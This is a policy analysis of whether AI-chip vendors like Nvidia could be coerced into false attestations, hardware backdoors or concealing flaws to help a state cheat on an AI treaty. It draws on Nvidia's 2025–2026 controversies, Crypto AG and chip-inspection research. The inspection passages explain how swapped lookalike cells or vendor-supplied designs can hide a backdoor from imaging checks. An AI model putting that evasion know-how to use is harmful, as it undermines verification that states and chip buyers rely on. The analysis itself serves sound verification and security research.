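Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later it gave its reasons in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*. It argued that a hidden control in a chip is a single point of failure that criminals and hostile states can find and use. Its main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have held a spare key to. Researchers found flaws in the design, and buyers did not want a product with a government key in it. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with phones that owners can locate or erase remotely, because those features are optional software that the user controls.

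The reasoning is sound, and most security engineers would agree with it. But the denial is weak evidence about Nvidia's conduct, since an honest vendor and a complicit one would publish the same statement. It also covers only backdoors, not false attestations or delayed repairs. The denial would, however, make the discovery of a backdoor more damaging, because customers and shareholders would learn that the company had also lied to them about it in writing.

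The episode shows how much Nvidia depended on both governments. It needed Washington's permission to sell the H20 and Beijing's permission for anyone to buy it, and it obtained the first within weeks of losing the second. The White House then expected 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China, according to later testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described by Bardella (2026) in *THE AGENDA*. Nvidia held that the Constitution and export law forbid such a fee. Teter said the company disclosed the demand to investors and paid nothing. Huang also discussed the level of fees with President Trump, who asked how different percentages would affect sales.

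Nvidia's dispute over the fee could reassure a rival state somewhat, since it shows that the company doesn't always do what its government wants. But the government was publicly demanding money, and Nvidia had a legal argument and a financial reason to resist. The dispute doesn't show how the company would respond to a request for a secret favor with no immediate financial cost.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

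The American proposals that the Chinese regulator cited were real. In May 2025, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, so that the government can tell when smugglers have taken them to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three methods the draft allows: inspections of data centers, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals used to measure distance.

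The signals work by timing. As in attestation, the chip signs a fresh random number, here sent by a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If the answer comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, since the signal has to go there and back. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer. A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Beijing would always answer too late.

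Supporters say the technology exists and that companies' own checks have failed to stop smuggling. When a congressional committee asked whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold, Teter answered, "Every one? No." Opponents doubt the method is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia's argument about trust also applies, because every foreign customer would be buying a chip that reports to somebody on the American government's orders.

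A location check of this kind is public and gives nobody access to the model or the data on the chip, so it is not a backdoor. China would still have reason to dislike it. Location checking relies on the same root of trust as attestation, so outsiders would have to trust the vendor for more. The bill would also establish that the home state may order a vendor to add a function to its chips for national security, and a Chinese official may well doubt that every such order would be public.

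### China turns to its own suppliers

Nvidia lost its Chinese business despite its denial. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in October Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing had wanted for years to replace foreign chips with domestic ones, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss was due to fear of American backdoors and how much to industrial policy. The fear was probably partly genuine and also a convenient reason to favor domestic chips.

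The White House later approved sales to China of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* quotes Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, who worried about enforcing limits on the chips and about the precedent for more advanced ones. Nvidia's November 2026 forecast still included no revenue from these sales.

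Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on competition with China, argued in a letter that Chinese chips remained far behind and that Huawei's flagship chip seemed to come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found that the buyers of Nvidia hardware included Chinese institutions under American sanctions.

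Chinese organizations kept acquiring Nvidia chips after their own regulator had publicly raised the possibility of a backdoor. They might have judged the suspicion false, or decided that a chip in a closed room with no internet connection could do little harm. Either way, suspicion alone did not end demand where the alternatives were worse, which counts against the premise that customers leave a vendor they suspect. But using a chip to train a model in China requires much less trust than accepting its attestation about a model in America, and a buyer could sensibly do the first and refuse the second.

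China's official ban on Nvidia, whatever its motives, weakens the reputation argument, because China has already imposed the penalty it would have threatened Nvidia with for helping Washington. A vendor that has lost a customer because it was suspected of helping its government has less of that customer's business left to lose if it does help.

### The scandal of November 2026

In the fall of 2026 Nvidia faced the opposite accusation, that it had helped China. Reporters had tracked shipments of restricted chips to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and reported that some may have gone on to China. Huang had also had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom some in Washington suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026), a report by the Associated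 Press, Huang resigned on November 11 and then asked to come back, but the board firmly refused. It reinstated him on November 23 at President Trump's behest, after the administration had told the company that he was no risk to national security.

Congress questioned Huang in private on December 1 and in public on December 3. A Democratic lawmaker who attended the private session said Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). His defense was that Nvidia did not know, according to Gioino's summary in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). A Republican senator has asked for letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company.

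In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He said he had given the former executive no confidential information and had not believed she was a spy, and he promised to cooperate with inquiries about Megaspeed. He also announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls.

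In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists what he said he could not recall or did not know, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what it had done to check the company, and why it had stopped selling to it. These are the judgments of politicians who want stricter export controls. Vice President Vance stressed on December 7 that Huang was not under federal investigation.

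The least flattering evidence about Nvidia's candor is how Huang's statements about chip diversion changed. According to a June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, he said in a May 2025 interview that there was no evidence of diversion, and in a November interview that there was no diversion. He may have believed it. But a company that doesn't know where its chips are can't honestly rule out that some are in China. To a rival state, an executive who gives confident assurances without checking is not much better than one who lies.

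Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, described a similar gap in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could build the location safeguards in the bill. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," and reports that, according to him, they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine that interviewed him. His account is compatible with Nvidia's denial of backdoors, because he said the company could add tracking, not that it already tracks its chips. If his account is accurate, though, Nvidia let its industry association tell Congress that something might be impossible while its own engineers thought it was easy.

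Something similar happened with Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025. Newsroom America describes it as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centers, which could also show what country the chips were in. At the time, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling." Both descriptions can be true, but Nvidia emphasized the service to customers when speaking to the market and the service to the government when speaking to the Senate.

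Foster's bill was not yet law. In mid-November it was one of three chip security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defense bill. In early December Moolenaar and Mast were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

The scandal had no visible effect on sales. Nvidia issued its forecast of $130 billion about a week after Huang resigned. But nobody had accused Nvidia of deceiving the people who use its chips, and the fact that other chips had reached China gave American customers no reason to distrust an enclave. The forecast is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to sales after a false attestation.

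The public Senate hearing gives a rival state more evidence about who controls the company. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said much the same in his own statement, in which he said that the government sets policy, that Nvidia's duty is "to comply fully," and that "America's national security comes first." He was talking about export rules, and an American executive testifying there could hardly have said anything else. Even so, a Chinese official who reads those words will find it hard to believe that Nvidia would refuse a request from its government for the sake of customers in Brazil.

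Huang's reinstatement may be even more important, because it bears on whether Nvidia's managers would put the company's interests above the government's. The chief executive now owes his position to the president's intervention, and the directors have learned what happens when they resist such intervention. Broadband Breakfast quotes Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, as saying she didn't believe a president should have that kind of power. Nothing suggests that Trump asked for a favor in return, but the directors publicly gave way on a decision that is normally theirs alone, apparently without any law requiring them to.

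### The promise to Beijing

The last episode concerns a commitment Nvidia made to the Chinese government in 2020. Nvidia wanted to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment connects large numbers of chips in a data center. Mellanox had customers in China, so the deal needed approval from China's antitrust regulator. One of the conditions the regulator published that year required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms.

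Teter told the two House committees under oath on December 2, 2026, that there were also "non public" conditions. Broadband Breakfast reports that the regulator threatened to block the purchase, and that Nvidia agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. Teter said China did not want Mellanox products to become American technology that Chinese customers could no longer get.

The same day, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar called this a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" to keep critical technology out of the United States. Five days later he and Mast released the transcript. Their summary, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), also raised the possibility that Nvidia acted improperly on behalf of Megaspeed, and criticized the company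 for helping Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips. Both documents are statements by the chairmen, not formal committee findings.

CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) reports, citing Chinese corporate and government filings, that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get around American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia didn't tell investors about it for more than three years. Teter's testimony establishes that the undisclosed condition existed and what it was for, but not that Nvidia meant to help anyone evade export controls, most of which did not exist in 2020. Antitrust regulators often attach conditions to mergers and keep some of them confidential, so the phrase "secret agreement" may make an ordinary kind of document sound more sinister than it was.

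The episode counts both for and against the reputation argument. It is the best evidence in the dispute that foreign business can make Nvidia act against the wishes of its home state. China then provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue and could veto a deal the company badly wanted, and Nvidia accepted a limit on what it could bring under American jurisdiction. But China has since lost both sources of leverage, because the deal closed in 2020 and the forecast no longer includes the sales. China can still threaten to punish Nvidia under Chinese law, as it did in September 2025, when the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions of the merger.

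The concession also shows that Nvidia can keep a promise to a government out of public view for years. Lawyers, executives and Chinese officials must all have known about it, yet Teter's account of its terms came out only after more than six years, when Congress questioned him under oath about something else. A false attestation would involve fewer people and leave fewer documents.

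## How likely complicity is to be discovered

The reputation argument holds only if complicity would probably be discovered. Nvidia's promise to Beijing stayed confidential for years, but nobody was looking for it. If a treaty depended on a vendor's chips, a rival state's intelligence services would be looking for complicity.

Discovery of the cheating would hurt the vendor's reputation only if someone also showed that the vendor knowingly took part, and customers believed it.

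*Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) examines how people have weakened encryption, deliberately or by accident. It assesses how secret a weakness is by how hard it is to find, how many people have to know about it, and how easily it could pass for an accident. False attestations, backdoors and silence about a known flaw differ widely in all three respects.

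### What each form of complicity leaves behind

A false attestation leaves no physical trace in the chip, so a laboratory could not detect it by taking chips apart. The only traces are the attestation report, which the rival state already has, and any records the company keeps of how it uses its cryptographic keys. Only someone with other evidence of what the machine was running could tell that the report was false.

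Such evidence might come from outside the chip. Gloria Z suggests checking a data center's declared work against its power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. This could expose a report that hid a training run. It would help much less if State A had shown State B's testers a tamer version of its model, because two versions of the same model use almost the same power.

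Someone could in principle find a backdoor in a chip, but few people are able to look for one. A backdoor in ordinary software is risky for its maker because hobbyists can take the program apart with cheap tools. Examining a chip takes an electron microscope and a lot of skill and time, and a few extra circuits are easy to overlook among billions of transistors. A chip vendor can therefore hide a backdoor more safely than a software company can. Asking the vendor for its blueprints wouldn't rule out a backdoor, since the factory could have worked from different ones.

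The number of qualified people is small. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and thought that perhaps a handful of groups were very good at breaking hardware. Another estimated that Europe had at least 200 serious researchers.

Even if someone finds a planted weakness, it may look like a mistake. In September 2006, a volunteer who prepared OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for the Debian version of Linux removed lines that a debugging tool had flagged as probable bugs. The change left the random number generator with only 15 bits of randomness, or 32,768 possibilities, so an attacker could find secret keys by trying them all. Anyone could read the code, yet the weakness lasted until May 2008. Schneier and colleagues think it was an accident,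 but they point out that a saboteur who had planned it could have blamed an honest engineer's ignorance of cryptography.

A vendor can also make excuses for a weakness that looks more suspicious. Intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for decades. According to the Crypto Museum, the company usually told doubters that the algorithm was old and that it would soon release a better one.

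Anyone who finds a backdoor that looks like an accident can use it. Dual EC, a random number generator in an American government standard, had a more selective weakness. Whoever chose its constants, allegedly the National Security Agency (NSA), could keep a secret number that made the output predictable. Anyone else would have had to solve an extremely hard mathematical problem to predict it. Such a weakness is much harder to explain as a mistake. A vendor may therefore have to choose between a backdoor it can plausibly deny and one that the rival state can't use against the home state.

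A vendor that stays silent about a known flaw leaves the least evidence of complicity, because the flaw really is an accident. An investigator would have to prove that the vendor knew about it earlier than it admitted and delayed the repair to help its government. Proving this is possible if an outside researcher reported the flaw, because the researcher has dated emails and will often publish after a few months whether or not the repair is ready. If the vendor's own engineers found the flaw, no outsider knows when they found it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a report in which Intel said its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024.

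### Comparing chips with their design files

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful public test of whether experts can find an altered chip. One of the researchers had designed several chips for his doctorate, so the team had both the finished chips and the original design files. They could not alter a finished chip, so they altered the design files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between the two (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*).

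A "red team" made ten small changes to the design of each of four chips by adding or replacing standard cells, the small blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation. A "blue team" then had to find the changes. It milled and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and joined thousands of pictures into one. Software lined up this image with the design file and checked whether each cell looked the way it should.

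The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, named after the approximate size of their smallest features in nanometers (nm). These are the results that Puschner and colleagues reported:

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
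| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, especially as dust and debris caused many of the false alarms. A cleaner room and a better microscope would presumably have improved the result.

AI chips are much larger, however. The blue team photographed just under one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip, while Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimeters. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of one H100, and the same rate of false alarms per square millimeter would produce about 300,000 of them. The H100's features are also several times smaller, so the pictures would have to be sharper. The problem of scale is mainly one of expense, because a government could afford many microscopes, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes ways to divide the work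 among layers, copies of the chip and electron beams. The government could also examine only the part of the chip that handles the keys.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures to find out whether blurred images or the chips themselves had caused the misses. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright spots, and averaged many copies of each cell to remove the noise. Their method found every planted change on all four chips, with fewer false alarms on three.

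But they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look the same from the back. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each, and the 65 nm chip had some near matches. In most pairs, one cell's output is the reverse of the other's. To see what an attacker could do with them, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor, which they did not manufacture. Swapping two or three cells was enough to disable a basic security check, and the kind of inspection used in the 2023 experiment would not have revealed the swap.

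More expensive imaging might distinguish some of these pairs, but sharper pictures alone would not solve the problem, because the cells themselves become more alike as chips shrink. Dorschel and colleagues expect this trend to continue in newer generations, though they had data from only one 28 nm chip. They also suggest leaving the lookalike cells out of the design, which increased the 28 nm processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

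### An honest reference design

That remedy requires the designer's cooperation, as does everything else in these experiments. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is "benign and free of backdoors" and that the danger lies in manufacturing and transport. Dorschel and colleagues assume the same and explicitly exclude disloyal employees at the design company. This assumption makes sense for a company that sends its designs to a foreign factory and wants to know whether it got back what it ordered.

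A rival state, by contrast, would have to rely on a reference design supplied by the company it suspects. If the vendor had put a backdoor in that design, the factory would have built it faithfully, so an inspection comparing pictures of the chip with the design file would find no changes. A complicit vendor wouldn't need lookalike cells either, because it could include whatever circuits it liked and document them as something else.

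A similar problem arose in Cold War arms control. According to Schneier and colleagues, the NSA wanted to use a Soviet-designed encryption system to prove that both sides were keeping a nuclear treaty. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons and others warned that such a system could secretly send information back to the Soviet Union, such as the location of missile silos. Simmons showed that one known cipher could encrypt the same message in two correct ways. The choice between them could carry one hidden bit, and checking the device against its specification would not reveal it.

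According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state that distrusted the designer would have to check that the chip matches the layout, that the layout matches the description of the circuit, and that the circuit itself contains no backdoor. The 2023 experiment tested only the first. The semiconductor industry has ways of doing the second, since companies extract circuits from competitors' chips for patent lawsuits. The third requires someone to understand what the circuit is for, and mathematical proofs of correctness are still hard to apply to anything as complex as an AI chip. A small, simple security module would be much easier to check.

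### Inspecting a sample of chips

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware for AI agreements, propose testing one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. Suppose that somebody has altered 1,000 devices. Each has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that at least one gets caught is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

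Their footnote mislabels this formula as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered devices. That probability is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The 63% they give for the chance of catching the batch is correct.

The chance falls quickly if the cheating is more selective:

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
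| 3,000 | 95% |

Ten compromised chips could be enough to cheat on a test like the one between A and B, since Nvidia's enclaves span at most eight GPUs. Inspectors would have to destroy about 9.5% of all the chips produced to have a 63% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Taking a few chips from the machine that ran the test would work much better, provided State A had no chance to swap them first.

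All these figures assume that inspectors recognize an altered chip whenever they examine one. If they did so only half the time, the 63% would fall to 39%.

However, altering only ten chips would be difficult, because someone would have to change the mask, the stencil that prints the circuit onto the silicon, for a special production run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee with manufacturing experience who said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Altering fewer chips gives the vendor a better chance of escaping the sample but makes it harder to explain why those chips need their own mask.

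Sampling doesn't help if the backdoor is in the standard design, because every chip in the sample then has it and matches its file. It also doesn't help against a false attestation, which involves no altered chips. Aarne and Petrie would combine sampling with oversight of the factories, but factory oversight also mainly guards against changes made after the design is finished.

### People who might talk

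If technical inspection can't find the deception, a person might reveal it. A leak becomes more likely the more people know the secret and the longer they have to keep it. The table shows the chance of at least one leak within ten years for each form of complicity, based on roughly how many company employees it might involve and assuming that each has the same independent chance of revealing the secret in any given year. All the numbers are illustrative.

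| Employees who know | If each has a 0.1% chance a year | If each has a 0.5% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (silence about a flaw) | 3% | 14% |
| 12 (false attestation) | 11% | 45% |
| 50 (backdoor) | 39% | 92% |

Nobody knows the true rate of discovery, but it is probably lower for this kind of complicity than for ordinary corporate fraud, because the company and the state would choose the participants carefully and the state could prosecute anyone who talked. An employee might also think that deceiving a rival state was patriotic, and so be less willing to report it than to report fraud against customers.

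However, the table leaves out the government officials who asked for the help, approved it and used the results. The vendor can't choose or supervise them. If 20 officials knew, the chance of a leak in the top row would rise from 3% to 21%, even at the lower rate. Some of them might know only that their state had cheated, not how.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests ways to make it easier for employees to report violations. An agreement might require a company to send its relevant employees on regular visits to an office secured by the rival state's inspectors. If everyone went and every visit lasted equally long, the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and a state could offer informants money or asylum. The working paper calls these methods relatively simple but says their effectiveness is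 unclear, because a state can restrict a violation to a small group of loyal people and watch them.

The same paper warns that AI may reduce the number of people who need to know about a deception. If AI systems did most of the engineering at a chip company, two or three managers might be able to carry out a deception that once required a whole department. The paper suggests that states might require such systems to refuse to help and to report violations. Somebody could remove that behavior, but then at least one more person would know the secret.

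AI tools now find software flaws in bulk, so a weakness planted in firmware is less likely to survive for years than it was when only a few specialists were looking. This should make vendors more cautious about planting one. But vendors keep their lowest layers closed, which leaves the tools less to examine. Finding many more genuine flaws also makes it easier to pass off a planted one as ordinary, and a vendor with a long backlog has a plausible excuse for repairing it late. The home state can also use the same tools to find a flaw itself, in which case it doesn't need to involve the vendor.

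### What a rival state would do with a discovery

The rival state's intelligence service is the most likely to discover complicity, since it has the strongest motive and can bribe, hack and eavesdrop. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for violations and probably report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

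One of Aarne and Petrie's examples suggests that intelligence agencies don't always report what they find. Israel discovered a secret nuclear reactor in Syria and bombed it in September 2007, in Operation Outside the Box, without first telling the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States made the intelligence public seven months later, and Israel did not officially admit to the attack until 2018.

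An intelligence service that discovered a vendor's complicity would have several reasons to stay quiet. Publishing the evidence could expose the spy or intercepted message it came from. If the weakness was a backdoor that anyone could use, the service might prefer to use it against State A's ministries and companies, which buy the same chips. State B could also respond to State A's violation by secretly breaking the treaty itself or by demanding concessions in private.

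The rival state would also have reasons to publish what it found. A scandal would damage one of the home state's most valuable companies and embarrass its government in front of its allies. China, for example, would like foreign customers to distrust American chips, particularly if Chinese companies had chips to sell them. The rival has more reason to publish if the backdoor works only for its maker, as the weakness in Dual EC did, because the rival then gives up nothing by revealing it.

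A rival state that discovers the vendor's complicity may not need to publicize it, because it can protect itself by no longer relying on the chips. If it keeps the discovery secret, the vendor's other customers learn nothing and the vendor loses little. A vendor that expects this secrecy has less to fear from a very good intelligence service than the reputation argument suggests.

### From discovery to lost business

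Even after a backdoor becomes public, it may not be clear who put it there. In 2003 somebody broke into a repository of Linux source code and inserted a few lines that would have given any program full control of the machine. Developers caught the change before it reached users, but nobody was held responsible, and Schneier and colleagues describe the attacker as unknown.

Each form of complicity is hard to attribute for a different reason. A false attestation carries a signature that traces back to the vendor's root certificate, but the vendor can say that a spy stole the key, and this could well be true. A backdoor in the standard design is clearly in the vendor's product, so the dispute is about whether anyone intended it. If the vendor stays silent about a flaw, there may be no evidence that it knew unless somebody has the internal emails.

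Customers then have to believe the evidence, and they will know that a rival state has a motive to lie. China's warning about the H20 came without technical evidence and did not stop Chinese organizations from acquiring Nvidia chips. Customers would take an accusation more seriously if independent researchers could repeat the finding. Researchers could do this for a backdoor because they own the same chips. A false attestation deceives one target once, so other people would have to rely on documents or a witness. The evidence of intent is therefore likely to be better for a false attestation than for a backdoor, even though the deception itself is harder to confirm.

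The chance of exposure (p in the refusal condition) is the product of these separate chances. The next table gives an illustrative guess for each one, assuming that the events in the rows above it have happened.

| | False attestation | Backdoor | Silence about a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds and publishes the problem | 15% | 40% | 90% |
| The evidence shows that the vendor knew | 60% | 30% | 3% |
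| Customers believe it | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of exposure | 4.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

If the government's rewards and threats are again worth $10 billion, the vendor in the strong-deterrence case refuses when the chance of exposure is above 2.4%. On these guesses, it would refuse to sign a false attestation or plant a backdoor but would agree to keep quiet about a flaw. The vendor in the weak case refuses only above about 42%, so it would agree to all three.

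Better inspection would hardly change the chance that a vendor's silence is exposed. Researchers already find most serious flaws eventually, so raising the 90% to 100% would increase the chance of exposure only from 1.4% to 1.5%. The chance is low because it is hard to prove what the vendor knew. If outsiders could reliably establish when the vendor had learned of each flaw and why the repair was late, raising the 3% to 30%, the chance of exposure would rise to 13.5%, the highest of the three.

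## Crypto AG: a trusted supplier secretly owned by intelligence services

The best-known counterexample to the reputation argument is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. The American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it together from 1970, and the CIA later ran it alone until 2018. The company's owners read messages that customers had bought the machines to keep secret from foreign governments.

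Most of the evidence comes from the CIA and the BND themselves. Greg Miller of the Washington Post obtained a secret CIA history of the operation, and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained a similar account by the BND, according to NPR's interview with Miller. They published their findings with Swiss television in February 2020. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, call both accounts self-congratulatory but trust the points on which they agree, because the agencies wrote them in opposition to each other. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, accepts the CIA history as authentic but finds errors in the history's account of Switzerland.

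### Hagelin's understanding with Washington

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded the company, made his fortune in the Second World War, when American manufacturers built about 140,000 of his portable cipher machines for the US Army. After the war he began work on a better model. His friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, visited the factory in 1946 and warned in his report that the United States would find foreign messages much harder to read if Hagelin kept improving his machines.

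Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes the deal that Friedman proposed in 1950. Hagelin would sell only machines that the Americans could break, the CIA would control sales of the new model, and Hagelin would receive $700,000. American officials twice rejected the proposal because they didn't trust Hagelin. He acted as if they had accepted it and sent them details of his customers and even a prototype. Dover and Aldrich date the agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951. Nobody put it in writing, but in practice countries that Washington approved of could buy the best machines, while others got older, weaker ones.

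Hagelin had reasons to cooperate: he liked Friedman, he was pro-American, and he expected compensation. The Americans could also hurt his business. Surplus wartime machines were already flooding the market and ruining his sales, in breach of his contract with the US government. According to the Crypto Museum, Friedman's agency used the threat of releasing more to keep control over him.

Hagelin lost customers because of the arrangement. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson 2020) quotes a 1956 letter to Friedman in which he complained that it was "no fun" to lose business this way. In 1957, with unsold machines piling up, he secretly sold 347 of the new model to countries on the forbidden list. Commercial interest did pull him away from the US government, as the reputation argument predicts, but he was thinking about the orders he knew he was losing, and much less about what customers might do if they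 found out.

In 1960 the CIA began paying Hagelin under a licensing agreement. In 1967, while he still owned the company, it brought out an all-electronic machine whose inner workings the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed.

### The purchase of 1970

French intelligence proposed a joint French and German purchase in 1967. Hagelin wouldn't sell without American approval, and the Americans refused to go into business with the French. On June 4, 1970, the CIA and the BND bought the company for $5.75 million and took half each, in an operation best known by the code name Rubicon. CIA spies later considered the operation the "intelligence coup of the century", according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

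The German engineering company Siemens was going to pose as the owner. It withdrew at a late stage but still helped. Dobson describes a contract that gave Siemens a 5% license fee and its representative a paid seat on Crypto AG's advisory council. The NSA trained a former Siemens manager, who became Crypto AG's chief executive in 1976. The American electronics company Motorola helped design other machines at the CIA's request.

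Hiding the new owners was easy. Years earlier, Hagelin had put the company under a Liechtenstein holding company to avoid taxes, with a local law firm's entity as its apparent owner. The real owner had bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, and the lawyers wouldn't discuss their clients. Bearer shares later hid the two agencies' ownership too.

According to Dobson, the only three people at Crypto AG who knew about the operation at first were Hagelin, his son and the general manager. A backdoor in a chip might involve far more employees, from ten to several dozen. Crypto AG could involve so few because people outside the company designed the weak parts, and its staff built from the designs they received.

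### How the agencies weakened the machines

A cipher machine scrambles a message with a key that the sender and the receiver share. If the cipher is good, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and there are too many to try. Dover and Aldrich write that Crypto AG's machines produced weaker ciphers than the buyers expected, sometimes with shorter keys, and that early press accounts were wrong to claim the machines secretly gave away their keys. The NSA still had to intercept the messages and do the calculations to break them, but it knew exactly how each machine worked and had the fastest computers in the world.

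Jacobs (2020), in *Maximator*, gives the arithmetic for a similar machine from the Dutch electronics company Philips. Dutch codebreakers worked with Philips on the cipher for a commercial model with the nickname Beroflex. To read a message, an eavesdropper had to find the one solvable case among 2^24, or about 16.8 million, systems of equations, each with 150 equations and about 110 unknowns. General-purpose computers of the late 1970s couldn't do this. Philips's own research laboratory therefore designed a chip for the job, and a device built from these chips got through one system in 150 steps, at a million steps a second:

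16.8 million × 150 / 1 million ≈ 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

A customer who tested the cipher on an ordinary computer would have found it unbreakable, but a government with the special device could decrypt its messages within an hour. The Dutch sold the device to the United States and several European partners. A weakness like this is a backdoor in the broad sense, but it is easy to excuse because it also looks as if the designers just settled for less security than they could have provided.

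### What the operation produced

Estimates of how many countries bought from Crypto AG range from over 60 (Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring) to over 120 (Dover and Aldrich). Jacobs estimates that the company had 70–80% of the market outside the communist countries. Its customers included Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, as well as American allies such as Italy, Greece and Spain. The owners agreed to give secure machines only to Sweden, Switzerland and the owners' own two countries.

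According to the leaked histories, the operation at times accounted for over 40% of the NSA's machine decryptions, and it was the source of 90% of the BND's reports on diplomatic traffic. Both agencies were celebrating the operation in these histories, so the figures may be too high. The specific cases are more persuasive. During the Camp David talks of 1978, the Americans read Egypt's messages to other Arab governments. Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the NSA during the Iran hostage crisis, said the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions on what the Iranians were thinking.

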